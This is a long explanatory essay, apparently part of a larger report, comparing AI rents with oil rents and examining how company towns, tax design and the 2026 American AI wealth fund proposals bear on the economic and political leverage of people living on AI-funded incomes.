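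The Pullman company could have afforded to lower rents. It lost about $52,000 on the contracts it won between August 1893 and May 1894, not counting interest or wear on its machinery, but it raised its dividends by $360,000 that fiscal year and had nearly $25 million in undistributed profits.

### What the cuts did to one worker's budget

Jennie Curtis, a seamstress in the repair shops, told the commission that her department's pay had fallen from $2.25 a day in 1893 to between 70 and 80 cents. Her father, who had worked for the company for 13 years, died owing it $60 in rent. The company made her agree to repay the debt at $3 every payday, according to testimony in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*.

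If she worked 12 days between paydays, her budget changed roughly as follows:

| | At the 1893 rate | At the 1894 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 12 days | $27.00 | $9.60 at most |
| Payment on her father's rent | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Left for board and everything else | $24.00 | $6.60 |

Curtis's $3 payments on the debt would have taken 11% of her old pay but took 31% of her new pay. She said she could not cover both the $3 and her board, and that a bank clerk insulted her when she paid less. When the strike began, she had paid $45, equal to 56 days' work at 80 cents a day, and still owed $15.

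Short hours hurt some workers more than lower pay rates did. One worker, Coombs, earned $345.68 in the year to April 1894, when he worked little more than half the normal hours. The average worker had earned $613.86 in the fiscal year before the cuts. Rent of $9 a month would have taken 18% of the average worker's earnings and 31% of Coombs's.

### The strike and the sale of the town

Pullman workers went on strike on May 11, 1894, after the company refused to restore their wages. It laid off the 600 employees who had not joined them and said there was nothing to arbitrate. The National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894* explains that Pullman could wait because railroads kept paying to lease its sleeping cars. Like the ruler of an oil state, the company had an income that did not depend on the people making demands.

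The American Railway Union threatened the Pullman company's income by refusing to handle its cars anywhere in the country. The boycott crippled rail traffic. Railroad managers helped draw in the federal government by hitching Pullman cars to mail trains, so that the boycott also delayed the mail. The government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent thousands of marshals and soldiers, bypassing the governor of Illinois. Dozens of people died in the fighting. The union's leaders went to jail, and the boycott collapsed in mid-July.

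The workers had enough leverage to disrupt the national economy, but the government ended the disruption by force. In 1932 Congress barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions against strikes.

A dispute over corporate law ended the company town. Illinois's attorney general, Maurice Moloney, argued that the company's charter allowed it to make railroad cars but not to run a town. The company replied that the site had been almost empty, so skilled workers would not have come without housing. In *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.* (1898), the court sided with Moloney on this point, with three judges dissenting. The majority thought private builders and shopkeepers would have met the workers' needs in a place so close to Chicago. It also thought that a town whose streets, schools and shops all belonged to one corporation was contrary to American institutions.

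The company sold most of the town in 1907, and residents had the first option to buy. It remained a powerful employer and had defeated its unions again in 1904, but it could no longer raise a worker's rent while cutting his pay.

### Scrip and the company store

The Illinois judges accepted that a company running a remote mine or sawmill might need to house its workers. Many American coal companies housed their miners and also ran the local store. Some issued scrip, private money usually made as metal tokens. A miner who needed groceries before payday could draw $5 in scrip, and the company would take $5 from his next pay. If another shop gave him $4 in cash for the tokens, he lost a dollar by shopping there.

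ADP's *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt* gives the familiar account, based on an interview with the historian Lou Martin. The economist Price Fishback found less exploitation. In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), he reported that company stores in nonunion areas generally charged about the same as nearby independent stores, and that miners were generally not in debt to the company store. Prices could be higher at isolated mines, but higher wages may have made up the difference.

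Fishback credits competition, both from other stores and from other mines. Suppose a miner earned $60 a month and a store overcharged him by $6. A mine that offered the same wage and fair prices would in effect pay him 10% more. Miners moved often, and a company with a bad reputation had trouble recruiting. *Unfettered*, a blog post about Fishback's work, adds that company housing rents were similar to or lower than rents in many cities.

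These findings describe what was typical, and Fishback notes that conditions depended on how scarce workers were. Miners had less choice during a slump. Competition over prices also did little to protect union members. In 1920, private detectives evicted unionized miners from company housing in Matewan, West Virginia, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed.

### Why United Fruit built schools and hospitals

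The United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten used census data from 1973 to 2011 to compare places just inside the company's boundary with places just outside. The comparison is informative because part of the boundary was unrelated to how promising the land was. An earlier version of the paper found that areas inside were 29% less likely to be poor.

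Méndez and Van Patten attribute the difference to the company's spending on schools and health care. Company documents show that managers worried about attracting and keeping enough workers. The company invested more where workers could more easily leave. The Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, says a foreign company can make a region worse off where workers are less mobile.

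The study measures living standards rather than political freedom. A company that needed its workers could still benefit from violence against them. In 1928 Colombian soldiers fired on people striking against United Fruit, killing an unknown number.

### Ford's five-dollar day

Henry Ford also raised pay to keep workers, but he attached conditions to the raise. In 1913 his car company had to hire more than 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000, because so many quit the monotonous assembly line. In January 1914 Ford announced he would pay $5 for an eight-hour day, up from the usual $2.34 for nine hours.

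About half of the $5 was officially a share of profits, which workers received only if the company approved of how they lived. Investigators from its Sociological Department visited workers' homes, asked about savings, drinking, marriage and lodgers, and questioned neighbors. Workers who failed could lose the profit share while they tried to improve, and those who did not improve within about six months could lose their jobs.

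This is an early example of **welfare capitalism**, in which employers provide benefits such as pensions, insurance or housing, partly to reduce turnover and discourage unions. The policy sharply reduced Ford's turnover within two years. It also gave Ford power over workers' private lives, because few employers paid nearly as much. A worker who disliked the inspections could take a job elsewhere for about half the pay, but Dana could lose all her income if she refused to let her payer inspect her home.

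Ford largely abandoned the inspections in the early 1920s, but company benefits spread, usually with little legal protection for workers. In *McNevin v. Solvay Process Co.* (1898), a New York court had treated a company pension as a gift, and employers commonly reserved the right to change or cancel their plans.

The Depression exposed this weakness. Many companies cut wages and dropped benefits, though some large firms kept their pensions. Workers who had bought company stock through savings plans saw its value collapse. Ford raised its minimum wage to $7 a day in late 1929, but within three years it was paying less than $5. Companies had less money, and with millions of people looking for work, they also had less reason to pay for loyalty. Both changes happened at once, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

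In 1935 Congress created Social Security, which gave workers some income that did not depend on one employer. Congress also strengthened the right to form unions that year, which gave workers more power to bargain over their pay.

### How Chilean landlords controlled votes

Employers can also use a job to control votes. Until 1958, many landowners in central Chile controlled how their *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the estates, voted. The parties printed their own ballots, so a worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for a Socialist ballot. Landowners taught workers to sign their names so that the workers could register, and went with them to the polls.

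Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why workers with good jobs were easier to control. Suppose life on an estate was worth $100 a month to a worker and the best alternative $70. The landlord could threaten to take away the $30 difference if the worker voted for the wrong party. If another estate offered the same $100, the threat would have little force. In Chile the alternative was often insecure migrant labor.

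Because employers already controlled people's livelihoods, they could deliver votes more cheaply than a party could buy them one at a time. Chilean parties could rely on landlords who had this control, whereas in Venezuela party workers controlled the food boxes themselves.

A law of May 1958 introduced a single official ballot that listed every party, so voters could choose in secret. Baland and Robinson compared the congressional elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. If landlords had been controlling votes, support for right-wing parties should have fallen most where there were many *inquilinos*. Their support fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more *inquilinos* than the median and by 16.2 points in the rest. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough measure of the votes landlords lost.

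In a more detailed analysis, municipalities where the *inquilino* share of the electorate was 14 percentage points higher had a right-wing vote share 6.1 points higher in 1957. By 1965 this link had disappeared. Other farm workers never showed the same pattern, which suggests that living on an estate mattered more than doing farm work.

The rise of the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters, could explain some of the change. Baland and Robinson also had to estimate how many *inquilinos* voted, because they had no direct record. But the link between *inquilinos* and the right was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, so it was not fading before the reform. Baland and Robinson later found separate evidence in land prices. They estimated that political control had accounted for 25% of the value of land in Chile before 1958, because buyers were paying partly for the votes that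 came with an estate.

### Political pressure at work in Russia and the United States

A secret ballot does not stop employers from pressing workers to vote. The political scientists Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi surveyed Russian workers and managers around the 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of workers reported political pressure at work. Companies were more likely to mobilize their workers if the company depended on the state or the workers had few other jobs to go to. The government could pressure the company, which could then pressure its employees.

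In a 2015 survey in the United States, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that about a quarter of workers had received political messages or requests from their employers. Many employers only encouraged workers to register or vote, but some warned that an election result could lead to job losses. Workers who worried about losing their jobs were more likely to do what their employers asked.

Baland and Robinson point out that the threat of dismissal can also deter workers from protesting or joining a union, even where ballots are secret. Before 1958, Chilean landlords questioned strangers who visited workers' homes. A government or company that paid Dana could watch her public activities too, perhaps with far less effort.

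### Which protections would remain

Dana would keep some of the protections these workers had, but she would lose the ones that came from being useful to an employer.

| Protection | How it helped workers | Whether Dana would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor that employers need | United Fruit built schools and hospitals to keep workers | No |
| The ability to leave | Miners could move to a better mine | Only if she could qualify for a payment elsewhere |
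| Rival employers | Mines had to compete on pay and prices | No, unless several independent payers owed her income |
| Unions | Railroad workers stopped trains for the Pullman strikers | She could join an organization but could not strike |
| A secret ballot | Chilean estate workers could vote against their landlords | Yes, as long as elections remained free |

Several payers would not necessarily compete for recipients as mines competed for miners. Mines competed because each miner brought in more money than he cost. If AI companies funded people's incomes directly, each recipient would be an expense, so a company might be glad to see Dana move to a rival. The law would have to give her a right to be paid whichever company she chose.

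An organization of recipients could still lobby, sue, protest and campaign, as American retirees do. It would have more trouble hurting an opponent between elections. Pullman could ignore its own factory workers, but the railroad union could hurt the company because union members worked for the railroads that used its cars. Dana's organization would have to find similar allies among people whose work was still needed, such as technicians at data centers or power plants.

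The Pullman ruling suggests a protection that would work even if no one needed Dana's labor. A law could forbid whoever pays her basic income from also being her landlord, bank or main store. It could also require payment in ordinary money that she could spend anywhere. Dana would still depend on the payment, but the payer could not take it back through higher rent or evict her for joining a protest.

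## Where AI rents resemble oil rents and where they differ

Private companies collect most of the income from AI. Oil income became clearly linked to lasting dictatorship only after governments took it over from private companies, so a large public AI fund could make AI rents more like oil rents. AI is arriving in rich democracies with broad tax bases, so voters start in a stronger position than most citizens of oil states did. But AI could eventually replace the workers and soldiers that even the richest oil states have needed.

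### Who collects the money

If government control of oil money was what harmed democracy, private ownership of AI may protect citizens, because officials would not have the profits to spend. But private ownership could also shift power from officials to companies that citizens cannot vote out, which would leave citizens little better off. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how concession agreements gave American and European oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East and weakened governments' control over their own territory. American states with more oil and coal also had less competitive elections for governor, even though private companies owned the resources.

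Whether a public fund would recreate an oil state depends partly on its size. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about 11% of GDP, and federal revenue is now about 17% of GDP. If AI rents paid for the whole transfer and other revenue stayed the same, federal revenue would rise to about 28% of GDP, and AI rents would supply 39% of it. Dana's $24,000 a year would cost twice as much and raise that share to 56%. The United States would then meet the usual definition of a rentier state, even before any fall in taxes on wages.

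It also matters whether the government could redirect the money, as rulers of oil states can. If a law sent AI income straight to citizens, the government would have no more to spend on police than before. Legislators could still change the law or ignore it, as Alaska's legislators did with the formula for the state's oil dividend.

### Sales, profits and rents

A fund can collect AI rents only if they exist, and high sales do not prove that they do. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue, though it counts sales through cloud partners more fully than OpenAI does. It had an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Excluding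 stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made an operating profit of about 15% of revenue.

The chip designer NVIDIA earned far more, with an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Some of this profit is a return on past research and risk. If an operating margin of 20% were enough to keep the company in business, the other $54 billion would be rent. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, and four such quarters of NVIDIA's entire operating profit would cover about a tenth of that.

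Part of NVIDIA's profit also depends on investors who cover AI companies' losses because they expect large profits later. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If those profits never arrive, AI companies will buy fewer chips, and the rent on chips will shrink.

Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limits what leading companies can charge. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

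Many businesses still pay extra for the best models. Worldwide business spending on AI reached an annual rate of $177 billion, according to *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. According to a summary of the report by 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, open-weight models processed 19% of the tokens (small units of text) that American businesses used but accounted for only 4% of their spending on models. Prices averaged $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Not all of that difference is rent, since a stronger model may cost more to run.

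Chinese competition has already led OpenAI to cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and Anthropic to abandon a planned price increase, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to its filing. If a payment funded by AI rents shrank, cheaper services could make up for part of Dana's loss.

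Rents are also hard to tax separately from other profits. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains that a government can, in theory, tax rents heavily without discouraging investment. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. It works properly only if the government shares losses as well as gains. At a 30% rate, a quarterly loss like OpenAI's would entitle the company to a refund of roughly $3.3 billion, which few voters would support.

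### How much the public would have to capture

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to become to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult. The model assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that running AI and complying with regulations takes 60% of its gross income. The required productivity depends on the size of the transfer and the share of AI income that the public captures:

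required productivity ∝ (transfer ÷ share captured)^0.66

At the current effective federal corporate tax rate of about 14.5%, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on tasks that machines can do. The table extends Nayebi's results to full public capture and to a payment as large as Dana's.

| Share of AI income captured | Needed for $12,000 per adult | Needed for $24,000 per adult |
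|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 times today's level | 8.8 times |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 5.1 times |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

Raising the rate from its current level to one third lowers the requirement more than going from one third to complete nationalization. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund a payment without giving the government control of the whole industry.

The estimates overstate rents because Nayebi counts all income from AI capital, including the ordinary returns needed to attract investment. In the model, four equal-sized companies earn half as much pure profit, relative to output, as two would, so breaking up a monopoly helps customers but leaves less profit for the public to capture. Nayebi does not conclude that governments should protect monopolies, which can also make customers and governments dependent on them.

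### Profits can leave, but oil fields cannot

An oil company cannot move an oil field to avoid a tax, but an AI company can transfer its models and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use them. Data centers are harder to move once built, though the company can put the next one elsewhere. Governments that compete for this business may keep little of the rent.

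This mobility gives companies leverage over the government and, indirectly, over Dana. Suppose her country collects $100 billion from AI companies at a tax rate of 30%. If it raises the rate to 40% and companies move a third of their profits abroad, it will collect only about $89 billion. Even legislators who want to increase her payment might decide against the higher tax.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest taxing AI where people use it. Under their "token tax", using $1 worth of tokens would incur, for example, 10 cents in tax. Cloud companies would check the token counts and report the tax due. The tax would apply only to final consumers' use, so that it did not discourage businesses from investing in AI.

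Companies would find it harder to avoid a token tax by moving a patent to another jurisdiction, but people who run open-weight models on their own computers might escape it. The tax also falls on sales rather than rents, so if competition had already pushed prices down to cost, companies would have to pass it on to customers.

Countries without leading AI companies would be in a weaker position than oil producers were. Foreign companies had to come to oil-producing countries to get the oil, which let governments renegotiate contracts or seize the fields. As Yew and colleagues point out, AI companies instead present themselves as suppliers of the resource. A government that seized a foreign company's data center might get the chips but lose access to newer models.

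A country that relies on foreign AI suppliers could tax AI use or payments to those suppliers, and Nayebi recommends coordinated audits to stop companies from booking the profits elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI-producing countries might try to block token taxes. Recipients could then fail to get the money even if their own legislature supported them. Open-weight models would reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but they would not provide a large rent to distribute.

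### Could AI replace soldiers and officials?

A government funded by oil still needs workers to produce the oil and soldiers to keep it in power. Iran's monarchy fell because it lost the support of both. Striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah's revenue in late 1978, and the army declared itself neutral in February 1979.

Some oil states have reduced the risk from strikes without AI. In several Gulf monarchies, foreigners do most private-sector work and can lose their right to stay if they lose their jobs. Citizens who strike there have less economic leverage than workers in a typical democracy. But these governments still employ many citizens and have to keep their armed forces loyal.

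Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state with no incentive to look after its people. They overstate the comparison by describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Oman's rulers built schools and clinics after a rebellion threatened them. Automated security forces are a better reason for concern, because they could make rebellion less threatening and so remove that pressure on rulers.

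Software could replace many officials before robots could replace soldiers. Korinek and Lockwood examine an economy in which machines do essentially all valuable work, including physical work, though they note that people may still want some goods and services from other people. Nayebi assumes that most tasks will still need people. In that model, those tasks become bottlenecks as automation speeds up everything else, so the people who do them could keep some bargaining power.

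A ruler could become safer by automating only part of the army. If drones let 5,000 guards do the work of 50,000 conscripts, the government could choose the guards for their loyalty and pay them well. The conscripts' families would lose influence long before the army became fully automatic. This reduced need for soldiers could weaken citizens more than any other difference between AI and oil rents, but no government has yet tested it.

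### AI does not run out

Oil fields eventually decline, and oil states have tended to become more democratic after production peaked. AI has no such natural limit, so citizens could not count on falling output to weaken a government that ignored them.

Particular AI rents may be short-lived. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and a company with the best model may lose its lead within months. A fund that held shares in only one company could lose most of its income even while the industry grew. If rents disappeared, the government would need another source of revenue. An oil state can respond by taxing its workers, which may give them more say. After near-total automation, there would be few wages to tax, so a fall in AI rents might leave citizens poorer without giving them more say.

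The price of AI shares can change much faster than the industry's output. In early November 2026, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). About a week later the reported target was $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, a fund's 10% stake would have fallen from $150–200 billion to $140 billion.

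A fund can smooth its payments by basing them on its average value over several years, as Alaska does in setting its limit on withdrawals. Smoothing protects people from a brief fall in prices but only delays cuts if prices stay low. Politicians could also blame the market for a cut they chose to make.

### How a broad tax base could shrink

Rich democracies now get much of their revenue from taxing wages and consumption, which gives working taxpayers some leverage and would help fund public services if AI profits fell. Norway had a similar tax base when it found oil, whereas Timor-Leste had almost none.

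This advantage could fade as AI replaces workers. Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. In the version of their result that Irwin and colleagues give, the maximum is:

(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output if capital receives 40% of income, and 9.5% if capital receives 90%.

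Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages decline. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, adding 25% to all prices is equivalent to taking 20% of both. The tax would therefore collect money from AI owners when they spent their wealth, even if nobody had a job.

Consumption taxes would do less to preserve Dana's political leverage. With a 25% tax on purchases, her $2,000 would cover $1,600 of goods and $400 in tax. She would be a taxpayer, but the government would only be taking back part of what it had given her. If she stopped spending in protest, she would run out of food before the lost revenue left the government short of money.

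Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more extreme economy in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing what people buy would then miss most of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best policy is to take a fixed share of AI capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. A government that did this would depend on AI capital for revenue far more than on its citizens, even though much of that revenue would be an ordinary return rather than a rent.

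Korinek and Lockwood suggest building public investment funds and spreading ownership of AI companies while other taxes still raise revenue. Acting early would also let voters set the rules while the government still relied on taxing their wages. Existing institutions might keep protecting citizens after the government came to rely less on those taxes, though the evidence from India, Colombia and Norway is too thin to show for how long.

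### Do AI companies need customers?

Oil states can sell most of their oil abroad, so they do not need their own citizens to buy it. AI companies and the businesses that use their technology sell a great deal to ordinary people. This may give citizens another source of leverage, because owners might support a basic income to keep people spending.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea in a model where business owners control policy. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each owner has a monopoly on the modern way of making one good. A tax on profits funds a basic income, and owners want the tax that leaves them the most profit.

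Suppose each good sells for $10 and costs $2 to make, and each person earns $100. People can buy ten goods, so the maker of the fifth already has customers and has no reason to support a basic income. The maker of the fifteenth has no customers and would favor a profit tax of about 42%, which would fund a basic income of $50, enough for five more goods.

| | No basic income | Basic income of $50 |
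|---|---|---|
| Goods each person buys | 10 | 15 |
| After-tax profit per customer, fifth good | $8.00 | $4.67 |
| After-tax profit per customer, fifteenth good | $0 | $4.67 |
| All owners' profits per person | $80 | $70 |

The owners get back the money they give away as sales, but as a group they still lose $10 per person, the cost of the resources needed to make five more goods. In Saint-Paul's model, when owners compete by lobbying, those who make necessities outbid the others and block the basic income completely. The basic income survives only if an owner who needs richer customers decides the policy. If the government could not collect enough tax to fund it, that owner would rather restrict AI to keep more people in skilled jobs.

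The model leaves out elections, exports and the possibility that owners would pay to prevent unrest. It also assumes that people still earn wages, since the basic income in its formula is proportional to them, so it cannot describe a society in which nobody has a job. Even so, it gives a good reason to doubt that companies would support Dana just to keep her as a customer. A company that paid her $100 would get back only the profit on the part she spent there.

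### The comparison feature by feature

The second column compares citizens' leverage under AI rents with their leverage in a typical oil state.

| Feature of AI rents | Effect on citizens' leverage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies collect most of the income | Stronger against officials, weaker against companies | Moderate: the link between oil and autocracy appeared around nationalization, but prices rose then too |
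| A public fund could supply most state revenue | Similar to an oil state, unless the money goes directly to citizens | Moderate for dictatorships, weaker for established democracies |
| Competition could remove the rent | Unclear: less money for rulers to misuse, but also less to pay recipients | Strong that prices are under pressure, weak on future rents |
| Profits and licenses can move abroad | Weaker, especially in countries without leading AI companies | Strong that companies shift profits, weak on how much AI rent would move |
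| AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers | Much weaker | Weak: plausible, but no country has tried it on this scale |
| AI does not run out | Weaker if the rents last | Moderate: oil states became more democratic after production peaked |
| AI share prices swing widely | Unclear: payments are less secure, but a shortfall could force the government to seek support | Strong on price swings, weak on their political effects |
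| AI arrives in democracies with broad tax bases | Stronger at first, then weaker if wages decline | Moderate on the initial advantage, mostly theoretical on the decline |
| Companies sell to the people who receive payments | Slightly stronger | Weak: the main support is a model in which lobbying can remove the benefit |

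## The 2026 proposals for an American AI wealth fund

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Trump administration and two leading AI companies all proposed giving the public a share of AI wealth. Sanders published the most detailed plan, a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund but give nobody a legal right to a payment from it. The other proposals leave open most of the details that would determine whether Dana could rely on the money.

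### Five degrees of control over capital

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the companies and machines that produce it. From least to most control, they are:

1. **Philanthropy.** Owners give money away if they choose to.
2. **Basic income.** The government pays cash. Citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate them.
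3. **A sovereign wealth fund.** The government owns shares through an investment fund, so it can also vote as a shareholder. It collects dividends wherever the companies move.
4. **Personally owned capital.** Citizens hold the shares themselves, and vote and collect dividends without going through the government.
5. **Capital with a shutdown switch.** Citizens also get a device that can direct, stop or even destroy some of the equipment.

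The switch would restore something like the power to strike, though Dana would lose the income from any machine she stopped. None of the 2026 proposals includes such a switch. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly as an illustration and warn that a way to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky.

More control over capital does not always make a payment safer. A basic income required by law could protect Dana better than a fund whose payout legislators set each year. Trammell and Ho also acknowledge that a public fund with a large block of votes might restrain companies more effectively than millions of small shareholders could.

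The proposals offer several reasons for a government to hand out capital instead of paying cash and letting people buy shares. Some people would save too little or invest badly, and one large fund may be cheaper to run than millions of small portfolios. Widespread ownership could also protect people who own nothing, because otherwise a few very rich owners of autonomous drones might gain power over everyone else.

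### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, chips, large models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

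The fund would keep its claim on profits that a company moved abroad, whereas a profit tax might miss them.

Sanders's office put the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and proposed distributing 5% of it each year:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person

Dana would get about $86 a month, roughly 4% of what she lives on. Paying every adult $24,000 a year at the same 5% rate would require a fund of about $128 trillion.

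Even $350 billion would be hard to raise. The bill bars any distribution that would require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than twice the operating profit NVIDIA would make over a year at its latest quarterly rate.

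*'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Sanders about this, he replied, "The American people are not going to lose any money," because the government would get the stock for free. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but Americans whose retirement savings include AI stocks would have their stakes halved, and anyone who came to rely on the payment would lose income if dividends fell.

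The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), however, reports a survey that found 69% support for making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

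### No right to a payment

According to the bill's official summary, the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury each year for direct payments "and other measures" to raise living standards. But the bill's text only authorizes Congress to appropriate the 5%, and in American budgeting an authorization permits spending without providing money. Congress would still have to pass another law to release the funds, and it could release less than 5% or nothing.

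Congress could also choose what to spend the money on. The bill lists health care, education, housing and the environment alongside direct payments, "in such manner as Congress may provide." It does not specify who would qualify for payments or how much each person would get. If legislators spent the whole amount on hospitals, Dana would have no legal claim to a payment. If they failed to pass a budget, her payment could stop, as food benefits did in 2025.

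The bill cites Alaska's dividend as a precedent, but legislators set that payment each year too.

### Who would vote the fund's shares

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. They would hold exactly half the votes in each company, enough to block a decision that needed a majority but not to pass one alone. They would also appoint directors to company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

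The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to one party. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the minority party's leaders would not submit any. The majority leader and the Speaker would only have to consult senior minority members of congressional committees about five of the seats.

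To keep the commission independent, the bill would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the 6–3 majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss officials who exercise it. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected many independent agencies.

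*Slaughter* may not apply to Sanders's commission. The Court listed issuing regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court as examples of executive power, and the commissioners would do none of these. But it also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties." Putting directors on the boards of private companies to pursue goals set by Congress comes close to that description.

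On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fights her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the central bank's protection because of its "distinct historical tradition." *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower 5–4 ruling, based mainly on the procedure that the Federal Reserve's statute requires. A new AI fund would have trouble using either version of the exception, since it would have no such history and would be governed by a different statute.

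A president who could dismiss commissioners at will would have great influence over half the votes in every large AI company. The White House could press a company to hire a political ally or to change how its chatbot answers questions about the government. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements, but the bill sets no quorum, so the remaining commissioners could keep voting the shares.

Congress could still write rules that make such pressure harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If any decision needed five votes and no party could hold more than four seats, one party could not act alone, but the fund might often be unable to act. Sanders's bill would at least make the commissioners publish their votes every quarter, so the public could see whom they had helped.

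### What the Trump administration wants

President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes in AI. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public." Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

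Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The term usually means giving people assets or opportunities early, so that the government needs to redistribute less income later. If people owned the shares outright, the plan would be fourth on Trammell and Ho's list, above Sanders's fund.

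The Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in AI companies. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, pointed out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

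Trump Accounts opened on July 4, 2026, so donors already have a way to give shares to individuals. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, planned to give one share, then worth $165, to each of more than 2 million children, mostly from lower-income families in Texas (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). In October, Elon Musk promised to give every child in America a share the following year (The National, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*).

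The investor Brad Gerstner, a prominent supporter of the accounts, expects private donors to commit more than $100 billion within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*. Split evenly among the roughly 73 million American children, $100 billion would be about $1,400 each. That would be a useful start in life, but it is too little to live on, and Dana is too old to have an account.

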